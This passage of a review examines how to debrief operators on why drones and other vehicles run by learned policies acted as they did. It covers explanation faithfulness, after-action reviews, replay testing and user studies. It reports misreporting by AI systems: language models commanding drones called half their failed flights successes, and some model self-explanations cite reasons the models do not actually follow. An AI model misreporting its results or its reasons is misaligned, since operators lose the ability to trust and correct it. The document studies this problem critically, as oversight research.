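The second and third findings would give reviewers specific moments to examine, including some where the mission succeeded anyway.

Vineis and colleagues collected 548 traces, and people wrote structured reference reports for 32 of them. The software's reports matched these references with an average score of 0.82 on a strict scale from 0 to 1. The same language model scored 0.06 when it filled in the whole report in one go. When the model wrote narratives directly from the traces, it failed completely for 99 of the 548, even after 20 attempts each. People judged 46% of the direct narratives in their sample to be unfaithful to the trace. They judged none of the 32 narratives from the full procedure to be unfaithful, although their scale also included "partly faithful".

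The researchers used a lightweight model, and a stronger one might do much better without the extra steps. The method can't explain anything that isn't in the log, and nobody has yet tried it on a vehicle.

Using a second language model as a checker had mixed results. When it rated the narratives' overall quality, it caught only 11 of the 33 that people had rated poorly. When it compared narratives with the structured report, it caught 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful, but it also rejected 20 that people had accepted. A checker like this could help flag sentences for a reviewer, who should make the final decision.

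### Citing the evidence for each claim

The text that operators read in a debrief can include the same kind of pointers. If it gives a battery reading of 14.1 volts at 11:02, it should cite the log entry, and software can confirm that the entry exists and contains that value. Vineis and colleagues tested their procedure as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pointers. They are still useful because a reviewer can check a claim without searching the whole log.

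An explanation can cite a real log entry for a claim that the entry doesn't support. The entry for 14.1 volts shows what the battery reading was, but not that the reading made the drone turn back. Claims about why the drone acted therefore need different evidence from claims about what it recorded.

| Claim | What to cite |
|---|---|
| "The drone turned back at 11:02." | The action entry and the position track |
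| "The battery read 14.1 volts." | The policy's logged input |
| "The reading was correct." | An independent measurement of the voltage |
| "It turned back because of the low voltage." | Replays with the voltage changed |
| "It would have got home if it had continued." | Simulated runs of the rest of the mission |

With no replays to cite, the account should say that the voltage was low when the drone turned back and leave out "because". Software could enforce this by allowing causal wording only when the model has a replay result to cite. An operator would then see at once which reasons the engineers had tested.

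### Chat or dashboard

A chat interface can make people less likely to look at the evidence, even when it is available. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* reports an experiment on reviewing security alerts after an incident. Software had classified drone network and flight data as normal or as a type of attack, and 57 people with experience of AI had to decide whether each classification was right.

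The researchers divided them evenly into three groups. One saw only the software's verdict. Another had a dashboard with Shapley values, general trends, counterfactuals and a tool for changing inputs to see whether the verdict changed. The third could get the same information by asking a language model, which ran the relevant method and summarised the result. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, six of which the software got wrong by design. Participants gave an answer before and after using their interface.

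| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the right decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the right answer when the software was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept the right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90). But when chat users started with the right answer and the software was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time. The researchers suggest that the chat's fluent answers made it easier to accept the software's conclusion without checking the data.

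The chat group scored 71%, only one point more than someone would have scored by accepting every verdict from the software, which was right about 14 of the 20 alerts. The dashboard group did only a little better, and its members also abandoned many correct answers.

The researchers did not describe the participants as working drone operators, and the explanations were about an intrusion detector rather than a policy that flies a drone. The result is still a good reason not to make chat the only interface in a debrief. The researchers recommend, but did not test, making users check the model's claim against a chart before they confirm a decision. For a turnaround, the software could show the battery and wind readings next to the model's answer and ask the operator to mark which readings support it.

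### When the language model flew the mission

In the systems described so far, a language model explains decisions made by another policy. Some drones now take their commands from a language model, which can also explain its own decisions. These explanations are not necessarily more reliable just because the same network made the decisions. The models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested reported half of their failed flights as successes, and they kept nothing between turns except the text of the conversation. When an operator asks such a model after the mission why the drone turned back, the model has to work from the transcript, much as an outside narrator would.

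A language model's explanations of its own answers can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped other models predict what the model would do in related cases. But about 7% of explanations from the most capable models, and about 15% from small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by acting. It chose to do nothing, and explained that it avoided acting when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to act.

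The reasoning a model writes before issuing a command is useful to log because it may contain a mistaken belief that led to the command. But it isn't a full record of the computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites several studies in which such reasoning left out factors that had affected the answer. People also often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong, according to research cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

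Reviewers should therefore test a model's explanation of its own decision by counterfactual replay, as they would any other explanation. If the explanation for turning back is a low battery warning, for example, an engineer can remove the warning from the logged conversation and compare how often the model turns back with and without it.

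## Running the review with operators

A structured review makes people state what they think before they see the evidence. The operator usually comes to the debrief with an idea of why the vehicle acted as it did. If an engineer who already has a checked log, replay results and a tested explanation saves time by presenting them as a finished verdict, nobody may discuss the operator's idea, and the operator may still believe it and act on it in the next mission.

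### The Army's review and its effects

The U.S. Army guide divides an after-action review into four parts: what was supposed to happen, what happened, what went right or wrong, and what to do differently next time. Participants judge the result against the commander's intent, describe events from as many points of view as possible, and agree who will make each change. The facilitator asks open-ended questions, which are less likely than yes-or-no questions to make people defensive, and lets participants judge their own performance. The facilitator leaves at the end so the unit can talk in private.

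The Army developed the review in the 1970s, but in 2011 Bliss, Minnis and colleagues still described the studies of its effectiveness as few and anecdotal, in *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process*. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. On average, reviews improved the results of training by $d = 0.79$, where $d$ is the improvement divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift someone from the middle of the group to above about 79% of it. The figure combines several kinds of result, including attitudes and knowledge. For task performance alone, Keiser and Arthur quote an earlier estimate of 0.67 by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli.

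Reviews were consistently more effective when they were fitted to whoever had done the task, whether an individual or a team, and when they used an objective record such as a video. Teams did best when they led their own reviews. Highly structured reviews worked better than loose ones in the military, but not in healthcare. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of this research for child welfare agencies, adds that reviews of individuals worked better when an expert led them and when they lasted more than 20 minutes. It also concludes that structure doesn't matter, which leaves out the military result. Vehicle missions have more in common with military exercises than with hospital work, so a fixed order would probably help.

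An effect of 0.79 is large, but like the result from the Israeli navigation course, it comes from people who reviewed their own actions. A debrief may well produce a similar improvement in operators' own choices, such as the route and the limits they set. Whether it improves their understanding of the vehicle's policy as much needs a separate test.

### The seven steps of AAR/AI

Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the Army's after-action review into AAR/AI, in which a facilitator guides an assessor who has to decide when to rely on an AI agent. Dodge and colleagues explain that the Army's review spreads knowledge within a team, whereas AAR/AI helps one person learn how the agent behaves. The table applies the seven steps of AAR/AI to the survey drone that turned back on a cold, windy morning.

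| Step | Question | Survey drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the assessment work? | The operator will review three decisions from one flight |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | What was the agent's task? | Photograph the site and come home undamaged |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What did the assessor intend? | The drone should carry on to the site |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did the agent do? | It turned back |
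| 5. Examine why it happened | Why did it do that? | The operator suggests the headwind, then sees replays that point to the cold battery |
| 6. Formalise learning from the decision | Would the assessor let the agent make this decision? What should change? | Yes, but with a warm battery |
| 7. Formalise learning overall | What went well or badly, and what should be different next time? | Warm the batteries before cold flights |

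The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision.

In step 3, the assessor writes down a prediction before watching the decision, because people who know what an agent did can easily believe they expected it. The written prediction records what the assessor expected, so a wrong one exposes a gap in their mental model. Khanna and colleagues also used predictions to get people to actively work out the agent's reasoning.

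Researchers have asked the question in step 3 in two ways, and a debrief needs both. Dodge and colleagues asked what *should* happen next, while Khanna and colleagues asked what the agent *would* do. An operator might correctly predict that a drone with a low battery will fly home, yet think it should stay with a person in the water. That operator understands the policy but disagrees with it, and has a disagreement to report to the developer. Another operator might be surprised when the drone turns back, then decide that the decision was sensible. That operator agrees with the decision but still has something to learn about how the drone behaves.

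The agent's explanation comes last, after the assessor has suggested a reason, because a fluent explanation can easily replace the assessor's own judgment. This seems to have happened to chat users in the experiment on drone security alerts. Assessors who write down a reason first may still change their minds, but the facilitator can see that they did and ask what evidence persuaded them.

Prediction is harder to test in a debrief than in these studies because the operator often already knows what the vehicle did. To get around this, the operator can write predictions before launch, or a colleague who didn't watch the mission can make them from the log. The engineer can also replay the decision with a different battery voltage or wind speed and ask everyone to predict the result before showing it. This is less of a problem for operators of underwater vehicles, who usually haven't seen most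 of the mission.

In the first trial of the process, 11 students assessed the StarCraft II agent that plans two decisions ahead (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020, *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*). To fit the work into two hours, they reviewed eight of the game's 22 decision points, with up to 5 to 7 minutes for each. Dodge and colleagues report that participants in this study and a later one said the process helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. Neither study had a group that worked without the process, so neither could show that it made people better at assessing the agent.

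### An experiment with ten faults

Khanna and colleagues ran that comparison with 65 people who had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. The researchers assigned them by coin toss, 33 to a group that used AAR/AI and 32 to a group that didn't. Participants joined by video call and began with a 30-to-40-minute tutorial. The researchers told all participants that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems in its decisions.

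Participants watched a recorded game, which paused at two decision points. Each time, they predicted the agent's next action, watched what it did and answered questions about it. They then saw part of the agent's search tree, which records the actions it considered and what it predicted would follow, and marked any problems they found. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision point.

The groups saw the same game and the same explanations, but they worked through them differently:

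- After watching a decision, the comparison group only described what the agent had done. The AAR/AI group also said why they thought it had done that and what they would change.
- The AAR/AI group answered the same three questions about every problem they reported, and could give each problem a label.
- The AAR/AI group had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The comparison group could move around freely.

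Each decision point contained five faults, meaning errors in the agent's reasoning. In one, the agent estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one soldier and 0.1% if it bought two. Participants could earn one point for marking a fault in the right place and another for describing it correctly.

| Average result | Without AAR/AI | With AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
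| Faults found (share of available points) | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Correct reports as a share of all reports | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The AAR/AI group found the equivalent of 2.3 faults each, compared with 0.8 in the other group. More guessing can't fully explain the difference. The AAR/AI group reported twice as many problems, which would usually turn up more faults by chance, but its reports were also more accurate. The group did better on every one of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues write that its members were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their score for finding faults was about three times as high as the other group's.

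It is less clear which part of the process helped. Both groups predicted the agent's action and saw the explanation last, so the experiment did not test the effect of either feature. The benefit could have come from the extra questions, the row-by-row search, the labels or the extra time, since the AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decision points. People whose labels described the game, the agent's reasoning or a counting error tended to score higher, but this may be because people who are better at assessing the agent also write better labels.

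Even with the process, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and over 80% of their reports earned no credit. Repeating a fault or describing it only partly also lowered the accuracy score. The test was easier than a real debrief in two ways. Participants knew that the agent would lose, whereas an operator reviewing a successful mission has no such warning. The researchers had also exaggerated nine of the ten faults. Nobody in the comparison group found the one they did not exaggerate, in which the agent's prediction for one half of the battlefield changed because of purchases in the other half.

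Adding reviewers could help. If each reviewer had an independent 23.3% chance of finding any given fault, five working separately would find about 73% of the faults between them. The real figure would be lower because some faults are hard for everyone to find. The five would also submit more than 50 mistaken or duplicate reports. Engineers should therefore treat reported problems as hypotheses to test by replay.

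The participants weren't operators, and the learned agent played a game. The participants could also inspect the agent's predictions, which many vehicle policies don't produce.

### Replay, recording or talk

Many debriefs include an on-screen replay of the mission. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (2024) covered 113 reviews from 91 studies and found that about half used technology to give feedback, but that there was little guidance on how to use it well.

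*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three review formats. At the University of Michigan and Oakland University, 66 people each supervised two simulated ground vehicles on a search mission. The vehicles continued past minor hazards, slowed down at "caution" signs, and stopped at "stop" signs to request help. Participants took over when necessary, corrected the vehicles when they misidentified target objects, and counted items in photographs as a distraction. They then reviewed four moments from the mission and completed a second mission on a new map.

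One group reviewed a replay with coloured overlays that showed each vehicle's state, the hazards on the road and the participant's own steering and braking. A second group watched a plain screen recording, and the third only talked with the experimenter. The researchers also measured situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) by pausing the missions to ask questions.

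| Review format | Improvement in performance | Improvement in awareness | Improvement in awareness, people who began below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with overlays | 24% | 19% | 72% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 10% | 22% |
| Talk only | 20% | 20% | 42% |

Across all participants, the differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.37 for performance and p = 0.64 for awareness). Talking improved awareness as much as the overlays did. The 72% figure is weak evidence because only 28 people began below average, about nine per format, and the differences between formats in this group were not statistically significant either (p = 0.10). The overlays may help people who start out with a poor grasp of the situation, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

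Performance clearly improved from the first mission to the second. But every participant had a review, so practice alone could have caused the improvement, as Dallas and colleagues acknowledge.

The similar results for the three formats are not very surprising. In every format, the experimenter told participants what they should have done at each of the four moments, which was probably the most useful information they received. This was closer to the critique the Army warns against than to a review in which people work out the answer themselves. The vehicles also followed simple rules that participants had already learned, so the overlays had little to explain. With a learned policy, a replay that showed which inputs changed the decision might make more difference. Until someone tests this, a team without special software can reasonably run its debriefs with a map, a video and a good list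 of questions.

### Briefing crews before the mission

If operators mainly need to know how the vehicle makes decisions, telling them before the mission might be simpler. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested two ways of doing so in a game where a person and a software agent each flew an aircraft. The team had to identify targets and then any weapons the targets carried, which meant flying within range of them. Weapons did less damage to the agent's aircraft, so the agent was better suited to the dangerous work.

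Of the 60 participants, 20 read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 had a practice round with the agent, and the rest had neither. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. Preparation mainly affected how people played. Those who read the document were quickest to send the agent after the weapons, but many then left all the risk to it and missed the bonus for finishing early, which the agent couldn't earn alone. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own targets. Those with no preparation began to adopt the same strategy in later rounds.

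In interviews, participants said the most useful information was how the agent chose its path and targets, and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Most found the exact formulas behind its priorities too complicated to use during play. These answers support giving operators a short description of how the vehicle usually behaves and what its limits are, and leaving the formulas to engineers.

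The study had no group that received a debrief, so it can't show whether briefing or debriefing works better. The agent was also simulated and followed written rules, and the participants were students and staff who played video games. With a learned policy, a briefing written before the first mission would probably be less complete, because nobody knows in advance all the ways the policy will behave. Debriefs can add what is missing. If a review finds that the drone turns back when its battery is cold, that belongs in the briefing for the next operator, who would otherwise have to discover it during a mission.

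### Debriefs in flight testing

Learned policies have flown a real fighter aircraft, with professional test pilots judging them. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, some against an F-16 flown by a human. Two pilots on board the X-62A switched between AI agents and never had to take over. Officials declined to say how often the AI won.

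The most detailed public description of the debriefs is *Autonomy for the World*, by an engineer at Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents. After flights, engineers and test pilots discussed whether the agent had made the right decisions at the right time, how well it had responded to its opponent's unpredictable moves, and whether pilots could anticipate and understand what it did. The last question is close to the prediction step in AAR/AI, although the company doesn't say whether pilots wrote their predictions down.

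In early flights, the pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built this limit into the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety at later tests.

The pilots noticed something that simulation scores had not shown. Before live flights, the company expected agents to win more than 90% of simulated fights they began from an attacking position, but this standard evidently did not rule out an unsafe approach. The programme's manager also confirmed in I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* that flight differed from simulation.

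This example involves a learned policy, a real aircraft and expert users, but it is a company's account of its own work. It covers only one case, doesn't compare this debrief with other ways of debriefing, and doesn't describe a method for explaining the policy. The pilots noticed an unwanted behavior and the engineers removed it by retraining the agent, apparently without establishing why the agent had learned it. That can be enough for a test team working directly with the developers. An operator who can't retrain the vehicle needs to know when the behavior will occur and how to avoid it.

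Rapid software changes also make records harder to use. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could switch the X-62A's algorithms in minutes, and pilots sometimes flew tests for two different programmes within hours of each other. A note that "the aircraft closes in too fast" is of little use later unless it identifies the agent that was flying.

### A plan for the session

Nobody has tested a complete debrief format for operators of vehicles with learned policies. The plan below combines the best-supported features and fits into 45 minutes, the most the Army guide allows for a platoon.

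Four people should attend if the team is large enough. The operator who ran the mission makes the final decisions about the next one. A facilitator asks the questions and keeps time. Ideally, the facilitator is not one of the vehicle's developers, who may be inclined to defend it. An engineer brings the log and the replay results. Someone who knows the mission's purpose, such as the commander, can settle arguments about intent. A maintainer should join if a sensor may have failed. In a team of one or two, the operator can lead the review from a written list of questions.

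Much of the work happens before the review session. Before launch, the operator writes down the conditions for success and a few predictions, such as how the vehicle will respond if the wind rises. After the mission, the engineer checks the outcome, chooses three decisions with the operator and runs the replays, but doesn't share the results until the group has discussed each decision.

| Minutes | What the group does | What the facilitator writes down |
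|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Restates the intent and marks each condition for success as met, not met or unknown | The outcome and the software version |
| 5–10 | Watches the track speeded up, while the operator points out anything surprising | The times of any other moments to check |
| 10–34 | Reviews three decisions, for eight minutes each | Predictions, suggested reasons and replay results |
| 34–40 | Hears the operator's decision about the next mission | Whether to send the vehicle, with what limits and how much supervision |
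| 40–45 | Assigns repairs and reports, and predicts what the vehicle will do next time | Names, deadlines and predictions |

Each of the three decisions follows the same order:

1. The engineer plays the recording up to the decision and pauses it.
2. Everyone writes down what the vehicle should do and what they would expect it to do. Writing separately keeps the most senior person's opinion from becoming everyone's.
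3. The engineer plays the decision, and the operator describes what happened.
4. Everyone suggests a reason.
5. The engineer shows the replay results, including changes that made no difference.
6. The operator says whether the vehicle should make this kind of decision again, and under what conditions.

Eight minutes is slightly more than the students had for each decision in the first AAR/AI study. But people in the study by Khanna and colleagues had 10 to 40 minutes and still missed most of the faults, so the group shouldn't treat the session as a full inspection of the policy. A crash or an unexplained turnaround deserves a longer meeting about that one decision.

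The crew of a small drone that flies every 20 minutes needs a shorter review. While someone changes the battery, the crew can answer the Army's four questions aloud and note the time of anything odd. They should stop for a full review if the drone turned back, missed a condition for success or did something nobody can explain.

The written record should be short enough for the next operator to read before launch. For the invented survey boat, it might look like this:

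| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Turned for home after line 8 with 38% battery |
| What the operator expected | It would finish all ten lines |
| Operator's first explanation | The battery was draining too fast |
| Explanation after replay | A false current reading: 91 turnarounds in 100 replays, but 12 with the buoy's figure |
| Would the operator allow this decision again? | Yes, once the current meter works |
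| Action | The maintainer repairs and checks the meter before the next launch |
| Prediction | In the same conditions, with a working meter, the boat will probably finish the survey |

The first explanation stays in the record because other operators may make the same mistake. The prediction lets the team check whether the debrief reached the right conclusion. One more turnaround wouldn't prove the conclusion wrong, since the policy turned back in 12% of replays even with the correct current. Two in a row would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so the team should reopen the review if that happens.

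## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

The prediction at the end of the survey boat's record will help to check one debrief, but only after another mission or two. Someone deciding whether to adopt a debrief system needs evidence sooner, and about its explanations in general. Tests need to cover both whether the explanations are faithful and whether they help the operator, because a system can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the network's full arithmetic would be a faithful explanation but useless to the operator. It is also possible for an operator to predict the vehicle's behavior well from a false reason.

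### Planting a fault

A tester can create a problem with a known cause and see whether reviewers can find that cause in the debrief. For example, the tester could make the survey drone's voltage sensor read half a volt low, simulate a mission, and give the log to reviewers who don't know about the change.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a test of this kind using agents trained to play Space Invaders. The researchers hid part of the screen from one agent so that it couldn't see its own ship. Sixty people who weren't machine learning experts watched videos of this agent and a normal one, and said which was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations and answered again. For half of the participants, each explanation included a generated image showing how the scene would have to change for the agent to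 act differently. The other half instead saw a similar real frame from another game of Space Invaders in which the agent had acted differently.

| Explanation | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked the faulty agent after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% | 90% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% |

With the generated images, 60% of people also worked out what the agent couldn't see, which nobody in that group had managed from the videos. The real frames often differed from the original scene in many ways, which probably made the important difference hard to spot. The drop from 63% to 47% came from only five people and could be due to chance. Still, accurate material wasn't enough to make an explanation useful.

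This test covers only the faults the tester thinks of, which is its main weakness. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark with faults that a drone operator would recognise, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a policy trained in summer but used in winter. They acknowledge that deployed systems also have messier faults, such as differences between the software versions used in training and in service.

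Testers should include some missions without a planted fault, because a system that blames a sensor every time would find every faulty sensor. They also need to plant many faults, because a system that finds 20 out of 20 could still miss about one in seven, by the same calculation as for a vehicle with 20 successful missions.

### Changing the cited cause

If the explanation for a turnaround is low voltage, the tester can raise the voltage in a replay and check whether the drone continues. If the reviewers found the explanation by replay, repeating their replay proves little, so the tester should work out what else would follow from it. For example, if low voltage was the reason, the drone should also turn back at the same voltage in still air, and continue with a warm battery in the same wind.

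Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of test for learned policies in Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools. They trained one policy to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Several systems then answered questions about the policies' decisions. A language model derived five predictions from each answer, each giving a change to the situation and the action the policy should then take. The researchers ran the policy in each changed situation and scored the answer by the number of correct predictions.

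A language model with no analysis tools got 14% right, and the best existing approach, a dashboard, got 20%. The researchers' own system got 46%. It splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by running the policy, and removes or rewrites those that fail. When the model was asked to reflect on its draft without running the policy, it got only 18%. All the systems that used language models scored at least 95% for fluency, so fluency did not indicate which answers were faithful.

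The 46% is useful for comparing systems, but it isn't the share of statements that were true. The predictions come from the explanation itself, so the test is easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims. No people took part, so it is unclear whether the more faithful explanations would have helped anyone.

Kim and colleagues found another problem when they tested explanations of ordinary classifiers, such as one that predicts diabetes. A language model with no analysis tools scored 0.74, the highest of any method, where guessing would score 0.5. It could often predict a classifier's behaviour from general knowledge. The same could happen with a drone that usually behaves sensibly, because any sensible explanation would pass the test. Tests should include decisions that common sense would not predict, such as a drone turning back because the sun is low.

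According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove whatever the explanation identifies as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. They treat a larger drop as a sign of a more faithful explanation. This test would mark a correct explanation of why the survey boat turned back as unfaithful, because the boat would have done better without the false current reading that made it turn back. For a debrief, the tester should measure whether the decision changes.

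Even then, accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows. One measure, sufficiency, keeps only the cited inputs and checks how close the output stays to the original. Another, comprehensiveness, removes the cited inputs and checks how far the output moves. In this invented example, the survey drone is far from home with a low battery and a headwind, and has a 90% chance of turning back.

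| Cited reason | Chance of turning back if every other condition is normal | Chance of turning back if only this condition is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Low voltage | 70% | 85% |
| Headwind | 30% | 70% |

Low voltage is the better explanation by sufficiency because it comes closer to causing the turnaround on its own, but the headwind is better by comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the chance of a turnaround by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for low voltage. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend partly on the purpose of the explanation. An operator who wants to know when the drone will turn back again needs sufficiency, while one who wants to know what to change before the next flight needs comprehensiveness. The second operator would learn that neither a warm battery nor a calm day is likely to be enough to prevent another turnaround.

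### Asking twice and predicting unseen decisions

An easier test is to ask the system about the same log twice, wording the question differently the second time, and compare the reasons it gives. Kim and colleagues ran every question three times and found that the average scores varied little. But individual answers can change while the average stays steady, so the tester should compare the answers themselves. This test can't detect a mistake that the system repeats every time.

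Reproducing a supplier's result also doesn't reveal which other results the supplier left out. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that hand-picked explanations can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even when outsiders have good access to the process. This is a good reason for the buyer, not the supplier, to choose which decisions to explain and which replays to run.

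The tester can also hold back some of the vehicle's decisions, then see how well the explanations of the others predict them. This test has the same two problems as with surrogates. Rare decisions such as turnarounds need a separate score, and a wrong reason can pass by coincidence. If cold mornings are also windy, for example, an explanation that blames the cold may correctly predict decisions caused by wind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which is about robot policies that put their reasoning into words, distinguishes faithfulness in behaviour, which can be judged from recorded examples, from proof that the stated reasoning produced the action, which requires an intervention. Held-back decisions are therefore useful for testing many situations quickly, but replays with the cause changed are better for confirming the reason.

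### Measuring what operators can do

An explanation that passes these tests may still not help an operator. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. They compare several tasks, and the table shows how these apply to the survey drone.

| Task | Example | Main drawback |
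|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it climb or descend? | Often easy to guess, and says little about a long mission |
| Identify the overall goal | Is it trying to cover the site or save power? | Needs several policies trained for different goals |
| Predict the next sub-goal | Will it start another strip or go home? | Someone has to decide what counts as a sub-goal |
| Say what would change the decision | At what voltage would it have continued? | The explanation may already contain the answer |

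Sub-goals and changed conditions are closest to the decisions an operator makes. The questions should be about new situations, so that people can't answer by repeating the explanation.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation. This is essential because people may do just as well with only a map and a video. Rachum and colleagues cite a benchmark of explanations for language models in which no method did better than giving no explanation.

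Finding faults is another useful task, and a hard one, since even people who used AAR/AI missed more than three-quarters of them. Rachum and colleagues would go further and measure how well the agent performs after someone has used the explanation to repair it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{faulty}}}{P_{\text{sound}} - P_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Here the three $P$ values are performance after the repair, with the fault, and without the fault. Most operators can't repair a policy, but the formula also works for changes to limits and procedures. For example, a drone might complete 90% of its surveys without the fault and 40% with it. If operators who received explanations get the faulty drone to complete 75%, they score (75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.7. If operators without explanations reach 60%, they score 0.4, so the explanations raised the score by 0.3.

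That difference could be negative. Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will leave people worse off than no explanation would, especially those that accurately report something that didn't cause the fault. They have not yet run the benchmark, and they plan to use a language model in place of a human developer.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

It is much easier to ask people whether they liked an explanation, understood it or trust the vehicle more. Gyevnar and Towers think such ratings are worth collecting, because people may not adopt a tool they dislike. But ratings are opinions, which can depend on how the question is worded and who answers it.

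Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how well ratings match performance. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people recruited online saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to pick the right goal. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

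| Explanation | Correct | Rated understanding (of 5) | Rated ease (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

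People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, although their accuracy with the sentence was little better than chance. The reward chart had the lowest ratings but the second-best accuracy. Most of its advantage came from one goal, losing a life, which people could recognise because the expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals, accuracy with the chart was close to chance.

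Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. With the highlighted images, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. An operator shown a similar image from a drone's camera could easily form a clear but mistaken idea of what the drone was trying to do.

The policies were learned, but the participants were members of the public who typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey. Some said the task or the explanations were confusing. Properly trained operators might do better, and their confidence might be more accurate. A buyer would have to test this, because high ratings from operators wouldn't prove it.

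*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. 189 people practised choosing the best age for someone to claim US Social Security benefits. After each answer, one group received a reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later. A second group received a statement with no new information, for example that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits. A third group received no explanation. Everyone then answered new questions without help.

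The average error was 2.5 years with useful explanations, 3.1 with empty ones and 2.9 with none. People were equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were useful or empty. "The drone turned back because conditions were unfavourable" is a similarly empty explanation, and a satisfaction survey might not reveal that it is empty.

Asking operators about trust as well as satisfaction may add little information. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), the two ratings rose together under all three types of explanation. Explanations should also aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum trust. If a debrief reveals that a drone can't detect power lines, operators should trust it less near them.

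### COGLE and the choice between two drones

COGLE tested a choice much like an operator's. It was part of DARPA's explainable AI programme, according to the COGLE Project's *COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation)*. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes the system and its results. Simulated drones carried supplies to field units in the mountains, and users had to choose the better of two AI-controlled drones for each mission. Both drones had weaknesses, and the risks depended on the terrain, the flight decisions and the aims of the mission.

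COGLE gave three kinds of explanation:

- **What:** a written comparison of what each drone did on the mission.
- **Why:** the abilities that accounted for the difference, which the researchers had identified through counterfactual experiments.
- **Where:** a map that highlighted risks, to help users interpret the flight plans and notice obstacles they had overlooked.

In one study, researchers gave participants the explanations after they had chosen a drone, to test whether this taught them to pick the better one by themselves. The explanations had only a small effect, and participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

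Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more helpful before the decision, when people could use them to make it. They based this on reflection about the study rather than a comparison of the two timings. Their conclusion is plausible because an explanation given beforehand only has to cover the mission at hand, whereas people given one afterwards have to remember the lesson, recognise when it is relevant and apply it correctly.

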